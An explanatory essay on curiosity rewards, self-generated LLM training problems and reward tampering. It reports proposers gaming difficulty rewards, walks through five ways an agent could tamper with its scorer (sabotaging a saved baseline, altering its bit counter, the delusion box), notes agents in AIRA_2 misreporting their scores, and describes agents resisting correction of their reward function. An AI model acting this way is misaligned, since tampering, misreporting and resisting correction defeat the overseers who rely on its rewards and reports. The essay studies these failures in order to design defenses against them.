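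This works because an ideal reasoner eventually has little left to learn. If a designer gave the same rule to an agent with limited computing power but used expected compression progress instead of expected information gain, a box that kept producing new strings could keep expected progress above the threshold indefinitely. The agent would then never return to its external task.

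## Agents that generate their own training problems

The box that keeps producing new strings is a thought experiment, but since 2025 researchers have trained language models on problems the models wrote themselves. A teacher that picks tasks from a designer's list can fail only by picking the wrong ones, whereas in these newer systems the part that earns the reward also writes the data.

A proposer writes a problem, and a solver tries it several times and learns from the results by reinforcement learning. The proposer earns a reward for how learnable the problem seemed, so it learns to write more problems of the kinds that scored well. The cycle then repeats with the updated solver. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Schmidhuber's work in the early 2000s, in which one agent invented questions for another to answer.

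### Rewarding difficulty in place of progress

A reward for measured progress would compare the solver's skill before and after it trained on a problem. Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that this measurement comes too late, because a generator has to decide what to produce before the solver uses computing time to train on it. A network could learn to forecast progress, but they expect this to be difficult. Each example for the forecaster may require a whole round of training, and a problem that was useful earlier may no longer be. When the solver trains on a large batch, it is also hard to tell which problems helped.

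Most designers therefore use the solver's success rate p as a stand-in. Zhao and colleagues reward the proposer with 1 − p, but give nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 − 2|p − 1/2|, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains agents to answer questions with a search engine, uses 1 − p without exceptions.

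| p | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Search Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula used by Zhao and colleagues gives the highest reward to problems that the solver almost never solves, although they write that problems of moderate difficulty earn the highest reward. The formula in *Search Self-play* alone would give the highest reward to an impossible question, so it needs a separate check that an answer exists.

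None of these formulas depends on what happens after training. Suppose the solver starts at 50% on two kinds of problem, and practice raises it to 90% on the first kind but leaves it at 50% on the second. Measured progress is 0.4 for the first and zero for the second. Absolute Zero's formula gives problems of either kind 0.5, and R-Zero's gives them 1.

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) predicts from a model's internal activity whether a problem will have a suitable difficulty, without the solver having to attempt it. The method roughly doubled the share of coding problems in the target difficulty range. The solver stayed fixed, so the result shows better control of difficulty but doesn't show that a solver would learn more from these problems.

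The solver's training score isn't a reliable measure of progress either. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), that score dropped sharply each time the proposer supplied new questions. A designer who added up only the recoveries between drops would record endless progress, which is the same error as clipping progress on the agent's own data stream.

### Absolute Zero: Python as the checker

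In Zhao and colleagues' system, one language model both proposes and solves problems about short Python programs. As solver, it may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. As proposer, it writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the correct output. The system rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs on two runs. Each attempt at solving earns only the solver's reward, so training does not directly push the model to fail on purpose to increase its reward as proposer.

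The process can start from a single program that returns its input unchanged. The average score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on nine coding and mathematics tests. That was 1.8 points above the best earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 curated examples. A model with 3 billion parameters gained 5.7 points, and one with 14 billion gained 13.2.

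The proposer's reward contributed little to these gains. On a general-purpose model, the full method raised the average by 7.0 points, and a version that never trained the proposer raised it by 5.6. *CompassPlay* repeats the comparison with a coding model. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty raised the coding average from 55.0 to 56.9 but left mathematics about the same, at 47.7 compared with 48.0 (the version without a proposer reward had only one run). Most of the benefit seems to come from practice on checked problems. These runs also provide little evidence of how well the reward would work with a proposer that had learned to exploit it.

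Some shortcuts still appeared. When Zhao and colleagues asked for a program f that built on an earlier program g, the model often wrote one that just returned g(x), which made the problem no harder. Other programs contained variables that could give away the answer. Removing these variables lowered performance, possibly because the proposer was then rewarded for a program slightly different from the one it had written. Rewarding the proposer for programs that differed from earlier ones had no significant effect.

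### R-Zero: majority vote as the answer key

R-Zero has no outside checker. The proposer and solver start as two copies of the same model. The proposer writes mathematics questions, the solver answers each one ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. In R-Zero's formula, p is the share of answers that match the majority, whether or not the majority is right. The solver trains on questions where three to seven of the ten answers matched the majority.

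*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that a curiosity signal should be based on how the environment responds to an agent's actions, not on the agent's own outputs. A model can be unsure of its outputs for reasons unrelated to its knowledge of the world. This objection applies directly to a reward based on agreement.

R-Zero still works at first. A model with 4 billion parameters gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests in three rounds. It gained only about 2.4 points when the proposer was not trained, so the reward mattered more here than in Absolute Zero. The model then lost 2.6 points in the fourth round. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round.

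### A problem family that stays at 50%

Suppose a proposer writes a program that scrambles a number through 1,000 rounds of arithmetic and prints whether the result is odd or even. Every new number gives a new problem. Assume the scrambling has no shortcut and the solver can work through only a few dozen rounds, so it has to guess and is right half the time. The program runs without error and gives the same output each time it runs on the same number, so the problem passes all of Absolute Zero's checks.

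With eight attempts per problem, the proposer's average reward under Absolute Zero's formula is

0.5 − 1/256 ≈ 0.496

The small deduction comes from the one problem in 256 on which all eight guesses are wrong. If the proposer posed the same problems in R-Zero, with ten attempts each, its average reward would be about 0.75 before any penalty for repetition. About 89% of the problems would enter the solver's training set, and half of those would have the wrong answer.

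After a million problems, the solver is still guessing. It needs 1 bit to encode each answer, as it did at the start, so its compression progress is zero. Rewarding difficulty has brought back the noisy-TV problem, which rewarding progress had largely solved. If a better solver learned to carry out all 1,000 rounds, the proposer could switch to 10,000.

This example follows from the formulas, and no published run appears to have produced it. Proposers without an outside check have instead drifted toward questions with no definite answer, which produce mixed results for a similar reason.

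### Ambiguous problems and wrong answers

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separately tested the effects of using a checker to decide which problems enter the training set and using it to supply the true answers for rewards. Their solver had to predict the output of Python programs and started at about 14% accuracy. When the training set included only programs that ran and gave a repeatable output, accuracy reached 67% to 71%, even when the solver was rewarded for agreement among its own answers. When every readable program could enter the training set, accuracy fell below 1% under all four combinations of rewards, including those based on true outputs.

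Pu and colleagues observed that, without the filter, the proposer wrote problems that were hard because they were ambiguous. The programs' output depended on random internal settings, on how Python displays decimals or on side effects. Solvers rewarded for agreement gave answers that agreed almost completely within about 200 training steps, but almost all of those answers were wrong.

To separate the two causes, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language that can't produce ambiguous outputs. Without the filter, solvers rewarded with true answers stayed near their starting accuracy of 53%, while those rewarded for agreement fell to 38% and 18%. They also let a fraction of the failed Python programs through. At 5%, the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but validation accuracy held up until the fraction was much higher,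 so a designer who watched only the validation results would notice the problem late.

Mathematics questions in ordinary language can't be checked by running them in an interpreter. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6-Sol judge samples of 200 questions from each round of R-Zero. The share of valid questions, meaning those with complete and consistent conditions, fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Huang and colleagues had expected R-Zero's agreement filter to remove ambiguous questions, assuming that the answers to these would agree very little. Instead, filtering lowered the valid share in the fifth round to 27.6%, because the filter keeps questions that get divided answers, and a question with a missing condition can easily get them.

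The majority answers used as the answer key also became less reliable. Huang and colleagues found that their agreement with GPT-4o's answers fell from 79% to 63% in three rounds. Over the same rounds, a fixed early solver's accuracy on the new questions fell from 59% to 47%, which they took as evidence that the questions were getting harder. Some of that fall may reflect invalid questions, for which GPT-4o's answer was no better than any other.

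Li, Huang and colleagues also measured how much invalid questions harm training. They trained two copies of a model on 1,273 questions each. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions, and the other 507 were invalid in one set and repaired in the other. The copy trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9 on mathematics tests. The copy trained on the set with invalid questions averaged 46.5, barely above the model's 46.2 before training.

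In a ten-round run, R-Zero's average score peaked at 49.1 in the third round and ended at 34.6, which is 11.6 points below the untrained model. By then, the majority answer was right on only 2% of the valid questions.

Their remedy, R-Quest, first trains the solver to reply "INVALID" to faulty questions, using labels from GPT-5.6-Sol. If more than half of the solver's nine replies to a question are "INVALID", the proposer receives a negative reward. R-Quest ended its ten rounds at 51.9, its highest score. From the fourth round on, GPT-5.6-Sol judged at least 94.5% of its questions valid. That share may partly reflect agreement with the labels GPT-5.6-Sol had supplied, but the test scores don't depend on this evaluation.

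On a separate set of questions, the solver rejected 86% of the invalid ones, but its overall accuracy implies that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. A proposer trained on these verdicts may learn to avoid valid questions that look odd. *Tool-R0* (2026) adds a similar signal for tasks that involve software tools, a rating of the task's coherence from 1 to 5.

### Old problems in new words

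Valid problems can still repeat one another. R-Zero penalizes its proposer for questions with similar wording. It clusters each batch of questions by BLEU, a measure of overlapping phrases, and each question loses reward equal to its cluster's share of the batch. If one kind of problem makes up 60% of a batch and falls into a single cluster, each of those questions loses 0.6. Rewording the same problems so that they fall into 20 equal clusters reduces the loss to 0.03 each.

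Li, Huang and colleagues found this kind of splitting in R-Zero's fifth round, where BLEU had divided the most common type of problem into 22 clusters. Three types made up 59.5% of a sample from that round. Over five rounds, the share of the five most common types rose from 17% to 69%.

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that R-Zero's repetition penalty fell during training while actual repetition rose, both within and between rounds. The same puzzle could appear once about chickens and rabbits and again about cars and wheels. The penalty also covered only the current batch, so the proposer could return to a type of question that had earned high rewards in an earlier round.

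R-Diverse has another model translate each question into a program with neutral variable names, then compares the programs. It also penalizes questions that resemble any from earlier rounds. After five rounds its average score was 52.6, compared with R-Zero's best of 49.1. In a rerun by Li, Huang and colleagues, the lead was much smaller, at 49.8 to 49.1.

R-Quest uses a frozen copy of the original model to compare each question with eight others from the same batch. One match is enough to remove the difficulty reward. If a share q of the other questions is of the same type, a question passes with probability of about

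(1 − q)^8

which is 43% when q is 10% and 6% when q is 30%. Doubling the number of comparisons to 16 made the questions more varied but lowered the mathematics scores, perhaps because it also removed harder versions of useful problems. Without the novelty check, R-Quest declined slightly over ten rounds, and without the validity check it collapsed. Since the comparisons don't reach back to earlier batches, a proposer could still rotate among a few families.

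Even a perfect novelty check wouldn't show that a problem is worth solving, because a proposer could invent a different scrambling method for every question and each would count as new.

### Padding and other feared failures

Designers have also guarded against failures that they anticipated but did not report seeing. In *G-Zero* (2026), the proposer writes a question and a hint, and its reward increases with how much the hint changes another model's answer. *G-Zero* subtracts a penalty for length because the proposer might write very long text to shift the answer artificially. A short but misleading hint could still produce a large shift.

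*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) addresses another kind of padding. Its proposer writes optimization problems, such as planning a schedule at the lowest cost, and standard software computes the best value. The proposer could enlarge a problem by copying part of it many times, but this wouldn't add much to learn. The reward therefore penalizes duplicated parts and favors constraints that link several decisions. This reward produced better results than one based on the solver's success rate, but a designer has to know in advance what useful structure looks like.

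R-Zero rewards questions to which one version of the solver gives mixed answers. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several versions disagree. Disagreement can reveal something that only some versions have learned, but an ambiguous question could also make them disagree, so the questions still need a validity check.

### Outside documents and outside tasks

A search engine gives the proposer material that the model didn't write. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents on questions from its own proposer and reports that they match or beat agents trained on human-made questions. Documents can provide new subjects and evidence for the answers, which a majority vote can't. But the web also contains many facts that nobody needs, so a proposer could ask for one obscure serial number after another, choosing pages that the solver finds about half the time. Each answer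 would be correct and well documented, but the solver might learn little beyond where to find such pages.

Rewarding gains on outside tasks addresses usefulness more directly. *CompassPlay* describes an earlier method, SOAR, that trains a copy of the solver on each group of new problems and rewards the proposer for the copy's improvement on reference problems. This rewards measured progress but requires a lot of computation. In *CompassPlay*'s version of SOAR, 20 steps took 109 hours of processor time, while 200 steps of its less compute-intensive method took 95 hours.

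The cheaper method estimates the improvement from gradients. If g is the gradient of the solver's loss on a new problem, g_ref is the gradient on the reference problems and η is a small step size, then

improvement on the reference problems ≈ η × (g · g_ref)

Suppose the solver has two parameters and g_ref is (1, 0). A problem with gradient (0.6, 0.8) would lower the reference loss by about 0.06 for a step of 0.1, and one with gradient (0, 1) would not lower it, even if the solver solved both 50% of the time. *CompassPlay* divides by the lengths of the gradients because a proposer could otherwise get ten times the reward by finding a problem with gradient (6, 8), which points in the same direction as (0.6, 0.8). This scaling also improved the coding average from 56.0 to 58.3, in one run of each version.

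The scrambled-number problems should earn little reward here, since guessing odd or even doesn't help with the reference problems. This protection depends on hiding the reference problems from the proposer, which otherwise tends to copy them.

### Endless patterns in simulated worlds

An agent in a simulated world could do without a proposer if it found an object that made new patterns on demand. No published experiment appears to have tested this with a reward for progress. Burda and colleagues rewarded their TV-watching agent for prediction error, so their result shows that the agent was attracted to unpredictability rather than to learnable novelty.

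Bhaskara and Wang's grid would provide the missing test with one small addition, a screen with a button. The grid has 450 learnable cells, each with a starting error of about 7.07, so an agent that learns every pattern once can earn at most 450 × 7.07, or about 3,180. Each press of the button would draw a new random pattern, which would stay on the screen until the next press. The agent could learn the pattern, collect about 7.07 and press again. After learning 450 of these patterns, it would have earned as much as the fixed cells offer in total, and it could continue.

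The screen is fully learnable between presses, unlike a noisy TV. If the reward covered only the current observation, the agent could keep earning it indefinitely. Rewarding signed progress on the whole history would limit the total, because a network of fixed size would eventually overwrite old patterns and the agent would lose the reward it had earned for them. A larger network would raise that limit without making the patterns any more useful.

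Procedural generators, which build new levels or landscapes from random numbers, can also supply useful novelty. Portelas and colleagues' walkers, for instance, could use what they learned on one generated obstacle course to help them on the next. A designer can check whether learning carries over by recording how well the agent does on its first attempt at each new level, with the difficulty held fixed. If first attempts improve over time, the agent is learning something general. With the button and its random patterns, the agent's first prediction of each new pattern would not improve, even after a thousand presses.

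## Tampering with the data, the score or the model

The agents described so far chose or built their data, or let their compressors forget, but the reward program still counted bits as its designer intended. An agent that can write to its own memory or change its own code can also tamper directly with the data, the score or the model.

### Five places to interfere

An agent could tamper with Schmidhuber's scheme at five points, from the incoming observations to the final reward. Suppose its compressor has already learned the lamp's pattern and needs 1,400 bits to encode the 800 flashes. The compressor has nothing left to learn, so without tampering, the comparison gives a reward of zero.

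| What the agent alters | Example | Reward in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming observations | Sends a gigabyte of pseudorandom data into its camera feed, then the seed | about 8 billion |
| Stored history | Deletes half the flashes after the old compressor's test but before the new one's | 1,400 − 700 = 700 |
| Saved old compressor | Replaces it with one that almost rules out red | about 3,234 |
| Program that counts bits | Makes the new compressor's count 1,000 lower than the old one's | 1,000 per comparison |
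| Reward signal | Writes a number straight into the controller's input | any number the signal can carry |

The saved compressor is the least obvious target. Suppose the agent overwrites it with one that gives red a probability of 1/1,024 and divides the rest equally among the other three colors. The 400 red flashes then take 10 bits each and the other 400 take about 1.59 bits each, or 4,634 bits in all. The current compressor still needs only 1,400 bits, so the agent receives about 3,234 bits of reward without changing its current model. It can do the same at the next comparison.

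Signed scoring doesn't recover this reward, because the current compressor never gets worse. The rewards no longer telescope, because each comparison ends at 1,400 bits and the next one starts at 4,634. If the designer raised every probability below 0.01 to 0.01, as Mittal and Gupta do, the reward would fall to about 1,890 bits, but the agent could still repeat the trick. It would be better to rerun the saved copy on the old data and check whether it reproduces the earlier result, though this works only if the agent can't also edit the record of that result.

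An agent can defeat signed scoring by altering the program that counts bits, even when the rewards telescope. With the altered counter in the table, the count falls from 1,400 to 400 in the first comparison, from 400 to −600 in the second, and so on. The total reward still equals the starting count minus the final count, but it has no upper limit because the counts can now fall below zero.

The same-data rule gives some protection against edits to the history. If the agent deletes half the flashes before either test, both compressors encode the same shorter record, and the deletion earns nothing. But the agent can still increase its reward by copying data. When the compressor first learned the lamp's colors, the code length fell from 1,600 to 1,400 bits. If the agent had first copied the record until it was ten times as long, the code length would have fallen from 16,000 to 14,000, for a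 reward of 2,000 bits instead of 200. (This assumes that the compressor encodes each flash separately and doesn't notice the copies.)

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the program that computes the reward from tampering with the information that program receives. Neither category includes finding an unintended way to score well while leaving the reward process alone, so the cipher box isn't tampering in their sense. They define tampering with inputs as changing, in ways the designer didn't intend, how observations relate to the relevant facts about the world. This definition is hard to apply to compression progress, which rewards savings on whatever data arrive. A string that the agent sends into its own camera feed counts as part of the history, just as a view of the room does.

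Some agents could tamper by design. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, for example, may rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function, once it has proved that the change is useful. Other agents might find a bug. Everitt and colleagues mention that in some versions of *Super Mario*, a player can run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. An agent that uses this bug to set its own score is still hypothetical, but animals have taken over a reward signal in practice. In a 1954 experiment, rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure center pressed a lever to stimulate it and neglected to eat.

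### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied what ideal agents would do if they could control their own observations. They imagined a delusion box between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step, the agent chooses an action and a program for the box, and the program can replace the real observation with any other. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

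They compared four agents, none of them limited in computing power:

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward, from 0 to 1, that arrives with each observation | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | A single payoff when its observations meet the goal, halved for each step of delay | Shows itself the shortest sequence that meets the goal |
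| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Shows itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of candidate worlds it rules out, weighted by prior probability | Does not use it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent has to weigh its confidence that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), if the agent optimistically expects full reward in worlds without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

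P > 1/(2 − r̄)

With an ordinary reward of 0.5, it needs to be two-thirds sure that the box exists, and with 0.9 about 91% sure.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence to use the box because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If it can reach its goal in ten steps by acting in the world, but the box can produce a convincing sequence in three, it uses the box once P exceeds 2^(3 − 10), or 1/128.

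The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to avoid mistakes. An ideal predictor makes more errors while learning a complex world than while learning that the world contains a box. Once the agent is confident about the box, it can block out everything else and predict its own repetitive signal perfectly.

The knowledge-seeking agent would get less utility by doing this. Suppose it considers eight equally likely worlds, each containing a box. Using the box to watch a signal it programmed itself would rule out none of them, while observing the real world might rule out seven. Its utility is minus the total prior weight of the worlds that remain, so it would get −1 with the box and −1/8 without it.

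Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments," and give proofs only where they can. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that the arguments for the first three agents are written formally but are not complete proofs. The argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers an optimal version that already knows its environment, and Ring and Orseau only expect the learning version to behave similarly.

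In a second model, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code unchanged. The box supplies full reward for as long as the agent can operate it, so the agent only has to avoid being altered. A curious agent with an endless supply of compression progress could have a similar reason to resist repairs.

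### A curious agent with limited computing power

An agent rewarded for compression progress would behave differently from all four. It wouldn't act like the prediction-seeking agent, because a repetitive signal soon offers no further compression progress. It is closer to the knowledge-seeking agent, but the argument that the knowledge-seeking agent would avoid the box assumes unlimited computing power. With that power, an agent that programs the box can work out what the box will show, so it learns nothing by watching.

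A limited compressor may not be able to do this. If the agent programmed the box to run Rule 54, the cellular automaton on which language models kept improving slowly, it could earn compression progress from its own box while learning nothing about the outside world.

The agent could earn much more if the box had a memory, which Ring and Orseau's version lacks. The box could then store random seeds taken from noise in the real camera image and, like the cipher box, produce strings as fast as the agent's sensors can receive them. The good result for the ideal knowledge-seeking agent is therefore little reassurance about a real agent rewarded for compression.

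The delusion box also covers only one of the five tampering points. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so the box can set the reward directly. Schmidhuber's agent computes its curiosity reward internally, and the box doesn't give it the access it would need to tamper with the saved compressor or the bit counter.

### Utility based on a model of the world

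Hibbard's remedy is to base the agent's goal on the state of the world instead of on its observations. The agent first learns a model q from its observations and actions. It then estimates the hidden states of the world and averages their utilities:

u(h) = sum over all z of P(z given h and q) × u_q(h, z)

Here h is the history, z is a possible sequence of hidden states, and u_q is the utility of that sequence. False observations make the agent's estimate of z less accurate, which usually makes it harder to choose good actions.

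In one of Hibbard's examples, the world contains a variable that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent scores a point whenever its action matches the variable's next value. It can be certain on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it averages

3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.875

The agent can also overwrite its observations. If it always did so, it would lose track of the variable and average only 0.5, so it leaves them unchanged.

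Hibbard acknowledges that his two examples are not a general proof. The incentive also depends on the agent being unable to predict the world fully. In a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs observations, so it has no reason to value true ones over false ones. The designer also has to describe something that the agent will find in its learned model, such as a particular person's health, and the description may match nothing there.

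Hibbard (2013) adds in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the method needs an accurate model. He considers this a modest requirement, because an agent whose model is inaccurate enough to mistake a pistol for a hair dryer has more urgent problems than self-delusion. The requirement is a bigger problem for a curious agent, which earns its reward by improving a model that isn't yet accurate.

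Improving the model can also change what the reward function measures. Everitt and colleagues (2019) give an example with two possible states of the world. One model might record 90% confidence in the first state as (0.9, 0.1), while its successor records the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses these numbers would favor the opposite behavior, although nothing in the world has changed. An agent that anticipates this problem may try to keep its current model, which would end its compression progress. Everitt and colleagues suggest either updating the reward function together with the model or having the agent plan as if its model will never change.

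Compression progress is also a property of the agent's model rather than of the outside world, so to use Hibbard's method, the designer would have to name the parts of the world that the agent should come to understand. Naming them requires much the same advance knowledge as a sealed test does.

### Using the reward only as evidence

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) describe an agent that treats its reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to maximize that function instead of the reward. This alone doesn't prevent wireheading, because the agent could manufacture evidence for a utility function that is easy to satisfy.

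They show this with a chess player that considers two utility functions. Losing is worth −1 under the first, which has probability 2/3, and +1 under the second, which has probability 1/3. Both assign zero to a neutral outcome. The agent can lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to +1. A reward of +1 after a loss fits only the second function, so the agent would become certain that losing is good, and it expects a value of 1.

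To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter restrict which actions the agent may take. The agent makes two forecasts for each state s that an action might lead to. B(r given s) is the probability that its sensor will show a reward r, and C(r given s) is the probability that the true utility of the state is r. The agent may take the action only if

B(r given s) = C(r given s)

for every possible reward and every state that the action might produce. If the agent fixes its sensor at +1 after a loss, B gives +1 a probability of 1, but C gives it only 1/3, so the action isn't allowed. Under the rule, the agent values losing at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3 and prefers the neutral outcome. It can still learn from rewards it didn't choose in advance, because the rule only stops it from planning to shift its beliefs in a particular direction.

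In a small simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state that falsely showed the maximum reward of 3. The restricted agent chose only actions that passed the test, and under most settings all of those actions left the sensor working properly.

The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It assumes that the two forecasts agree whenever the sensor is working, that at least one action passes the test, and that the agent won't damage its sensor by accident. Everitt and Hutter also warn that the candidate utility functions must not include one that places value on the sensor's reading itself. Such a function would rate tampering highly, and no reward could count as evidence against it.

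A designer could apply the same comparison to compression progress. Before acting, the agent would forecast the reward its scoring program will output and the improvement its current model will actually make. In the example with the sabotaged copy, the first forecast would be 3,234 bits and the second zero, so the designer could forbid the plan. The agent would have to forecast its own learning accurately, which Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect to be difficult. The comparison also wouldn't stop the cipher box, because the two forecasts agree in that case.

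### Judging changes by the present reward function

An agent that can rewrite its reward function may have no incentive to do so, depending on how it evaluates the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of agent.

A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. Its best plan is to install a function that always returns 1, the highest possible value. With a discount factor of 0.99, this yields a total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An *ignorant* agent uses its present function but doesn't realize that changing itself will change its later actions. It is indifferent to such changes and could damage itself by accident. A *realistic* agent uses its present function and foresees how changing itself would alter its later actions. Everitt and colleagues prove that this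 agent makes only changes that leave its choices optimal by its original function. A realistic chess player that found a command for setting its own utility to 1 wouldn't use it, because its future self would stop trying to win.

Everitt and colleagues wrote in a 2019 paper that Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose this solution, in his work on the Gödel machine. Applied to his curiosity reward, it protects some of the five tampering points but not others. Suppose the agent considers altering its bit counter. The present counter would measure 1,400 bits both before and after the change, so the agent would expect no reward from it. The same reasoning rules out writing directly to the reward signal.

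The saved compressor is harder to protect. If the agent uses the present counter to evaluate a plan to replace the saved copy, it gets 4,634 bits for the replacement and 1,400 for the current compressor. The plan still appears to earn the difference, 3,234 bits, because the counter is unchanged and only its input is false. The designer would have to define the baseline as the compressor the agent actually had before the update, not whatever is stored in a particular file. The history needs a similar definition.

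The method also doesn't protect the observations. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2016 that their result doesn't rule out a chess agent altering the chess program to report false wins. Ring and Orseau note that the Gödel machine's design wouldn't prevent it from using the delusion box.

A realistic agent will also resist attempts to fix a mistake in its original reward function. It may even stop exploring, since random exploration usually lowers expected utility. The 2019 paper shows this resistance in a small grid world where the agent should collect diamonds but starts with a function that rewards rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent walks past. An agent that foresees the correction avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as if its present function will never change has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. An ordinary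 reinforcement-learning agent changes the function to reward both.

The guarantee for the agent that ignores future changes requires two assumptions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and the reward must depend on the state of the world, not on what the reward function later becomes. The first fails if, for example, people can read the agent's reward function and treat the agent differently because of it. Everitt and colleagues leave curiosity and other intrinsic goals to future work, so their guarantees don't directly cover compression progress.

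### Keeping the scorer out of reach

A designer can also run the measurement on a separate machine. Mittal and Gupta call for treating the test as "a protected measurement instrument." For Schmidhuber's reward, this machine would keep the bit counter, the old compressors and a history that the agent can add to but not delete from. The agent would submit each new compressor and get back a single number.

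This arrangement would block three of the five kinds of tampering in the table: editing old records, sabotaging the baseline and changing the counter. The designer would also have to run the controller's training outside the agent's reach, or the agent could overwrite the reward after it arrived. An outside scorer would also stop an agent from misreporting its own scores, as some did in *AIRA_2*.

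The agent would still control its observations. Since the history includes its actions, the scorer could in principle withhold reward for data that arrived after the agent tampered with its sensors. Everitt and colleagues argue that a reward function with access to the full history can always avoid this kind of tampering, as long as some fixed policy reliably does the task. But their construction rewards only that policy, and a designer can't specify such a policy for a curious agent without already knowing what the agent should explore.

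Separation is also harder for compression progress than for an ordinary test score. In Schmidhuber's theory, a compressor is a program, and the scorer has to run it to check that it reproduces the history. An agent that writes its own compressor can therefore submit code that tries to alter the scorer when it runs. The designer can reduce this risk by accepting only the weights of a fixed neural network, or by running each program without access to the files that hold the scores. The first option limits which patterns the agent can describe, and the second works only if the isolation has no flaws. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to keep working as agents become more capable, so they prefer designs that remove the incentive to tamper.

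## Paying only for learning that matters

An agent that can't tamper with its scorer can still spend its time learning patterns that nobody needs. More accurate scoring doesn't help, because the agent gets the same reward for saving 200 bits on data from the traffic lights along its route as for saving 200 bits on data from a lamp it built that morning. To reward the two differently, the designer has to add information about how useful the data are.

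### Weighting progress by importance

Looks responds to Rayhawk's example of a pseudorandom string and its seed by suggesting that data be given weights in advance. An agent would get no reward for compressing such a string, but it would get some for compressing knowledge from books or images of human faces. He calls this weighted compression progress and admits that it is less elegant than the original. He also says it describes people better, arguing that even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they grow out of bodily experience.

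Looks gives no formula, but the simplest version divides the history into subjects and adds up

reward = sum over all subjects i of w_i × (bits saved on subject i)

where w_i is the weight of subject i. Suppose an agent can do one of three things in the next hour:

| Activity | Bits saved | Weight | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a book | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Studying faces | 400 | 3 | 1,200 |
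| Learning a seed from the box | 8,000,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

The weights make the agent study faces instead of choosing the box. The zero weight on the box's strings matters more than the other two weights. If the designer raised it to one in a million, the agent would earn 8,000 from the strings. The weight would have to be below 0.00000015 for the agent to earn more from faces, and it could overcome even a weight that small by making the strings longer. Any subject in which the agent can manufacture unlimited progress therefore needs a weight of exactly zero.

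The designer must also choose a weight for subjects that aren't on the list. A weight of zero gives the agent no reason to investigate anything the designer didn't foresee, which is also the main drawback of a sealed test. If the weight is positive, the agent can look for a kind of junk the designer forgot to exclude.

### Setting the weights

Looks doesn't explain who should set the weights. One option is to infer them from what people already single out. Gangloff (2026) does this for mathematics in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, using Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked proofs. The signs of interest are whether contributors marked a theorem as a main result, whether it is on a list of important theorems, and whether it has a name. Gangloff describes each theorem by measurable features, such as the length of its statement and proof, and fits one weight per feature.

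To test the weights, Gangloff compared theorems that people had singled out with others from the same field. The weighted features ranked the singled-out theorem higher in 78% to 83% of pairs, depending on which sign of interest was used. The ratio of proof length to statement length, which some systems use on its own, did so in 67% to 69%. A language model given only the statements reached 76% to 81%, and combining it with the features gave 81% to 87%.

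The three groups also largely agreed. When one shared set of weights replaced each group's own, the rankings kept 91% to 99% of their advantage over chance. Who sets the weights is therefore less of a concern, at least within mathematics.

But Gangloff measured theorems that people had written for other reasons, whereas an agent rewarded by these weights would write theorems to score well on them. The shared weights favor long proofs that draw on many fields, so an agent could raise its score by padding a proof with detours.

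An agent could also disguise junk as an important subject. A 512 × 512 pixel photograph of a face has three color values per pixel, and changing the last bit of each value makes no visible difference. The agent could overwrite those 786,432 bits with a pseudorandom string and then reveal the 128-bit seed. Because the picture would still show a face, the savings would count at a weight of 3. One photograph would earn about 2.4 million, roughly 2,000 times the reward for an hour of studying faces.

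### OMNI and the endless supply of dull tasks

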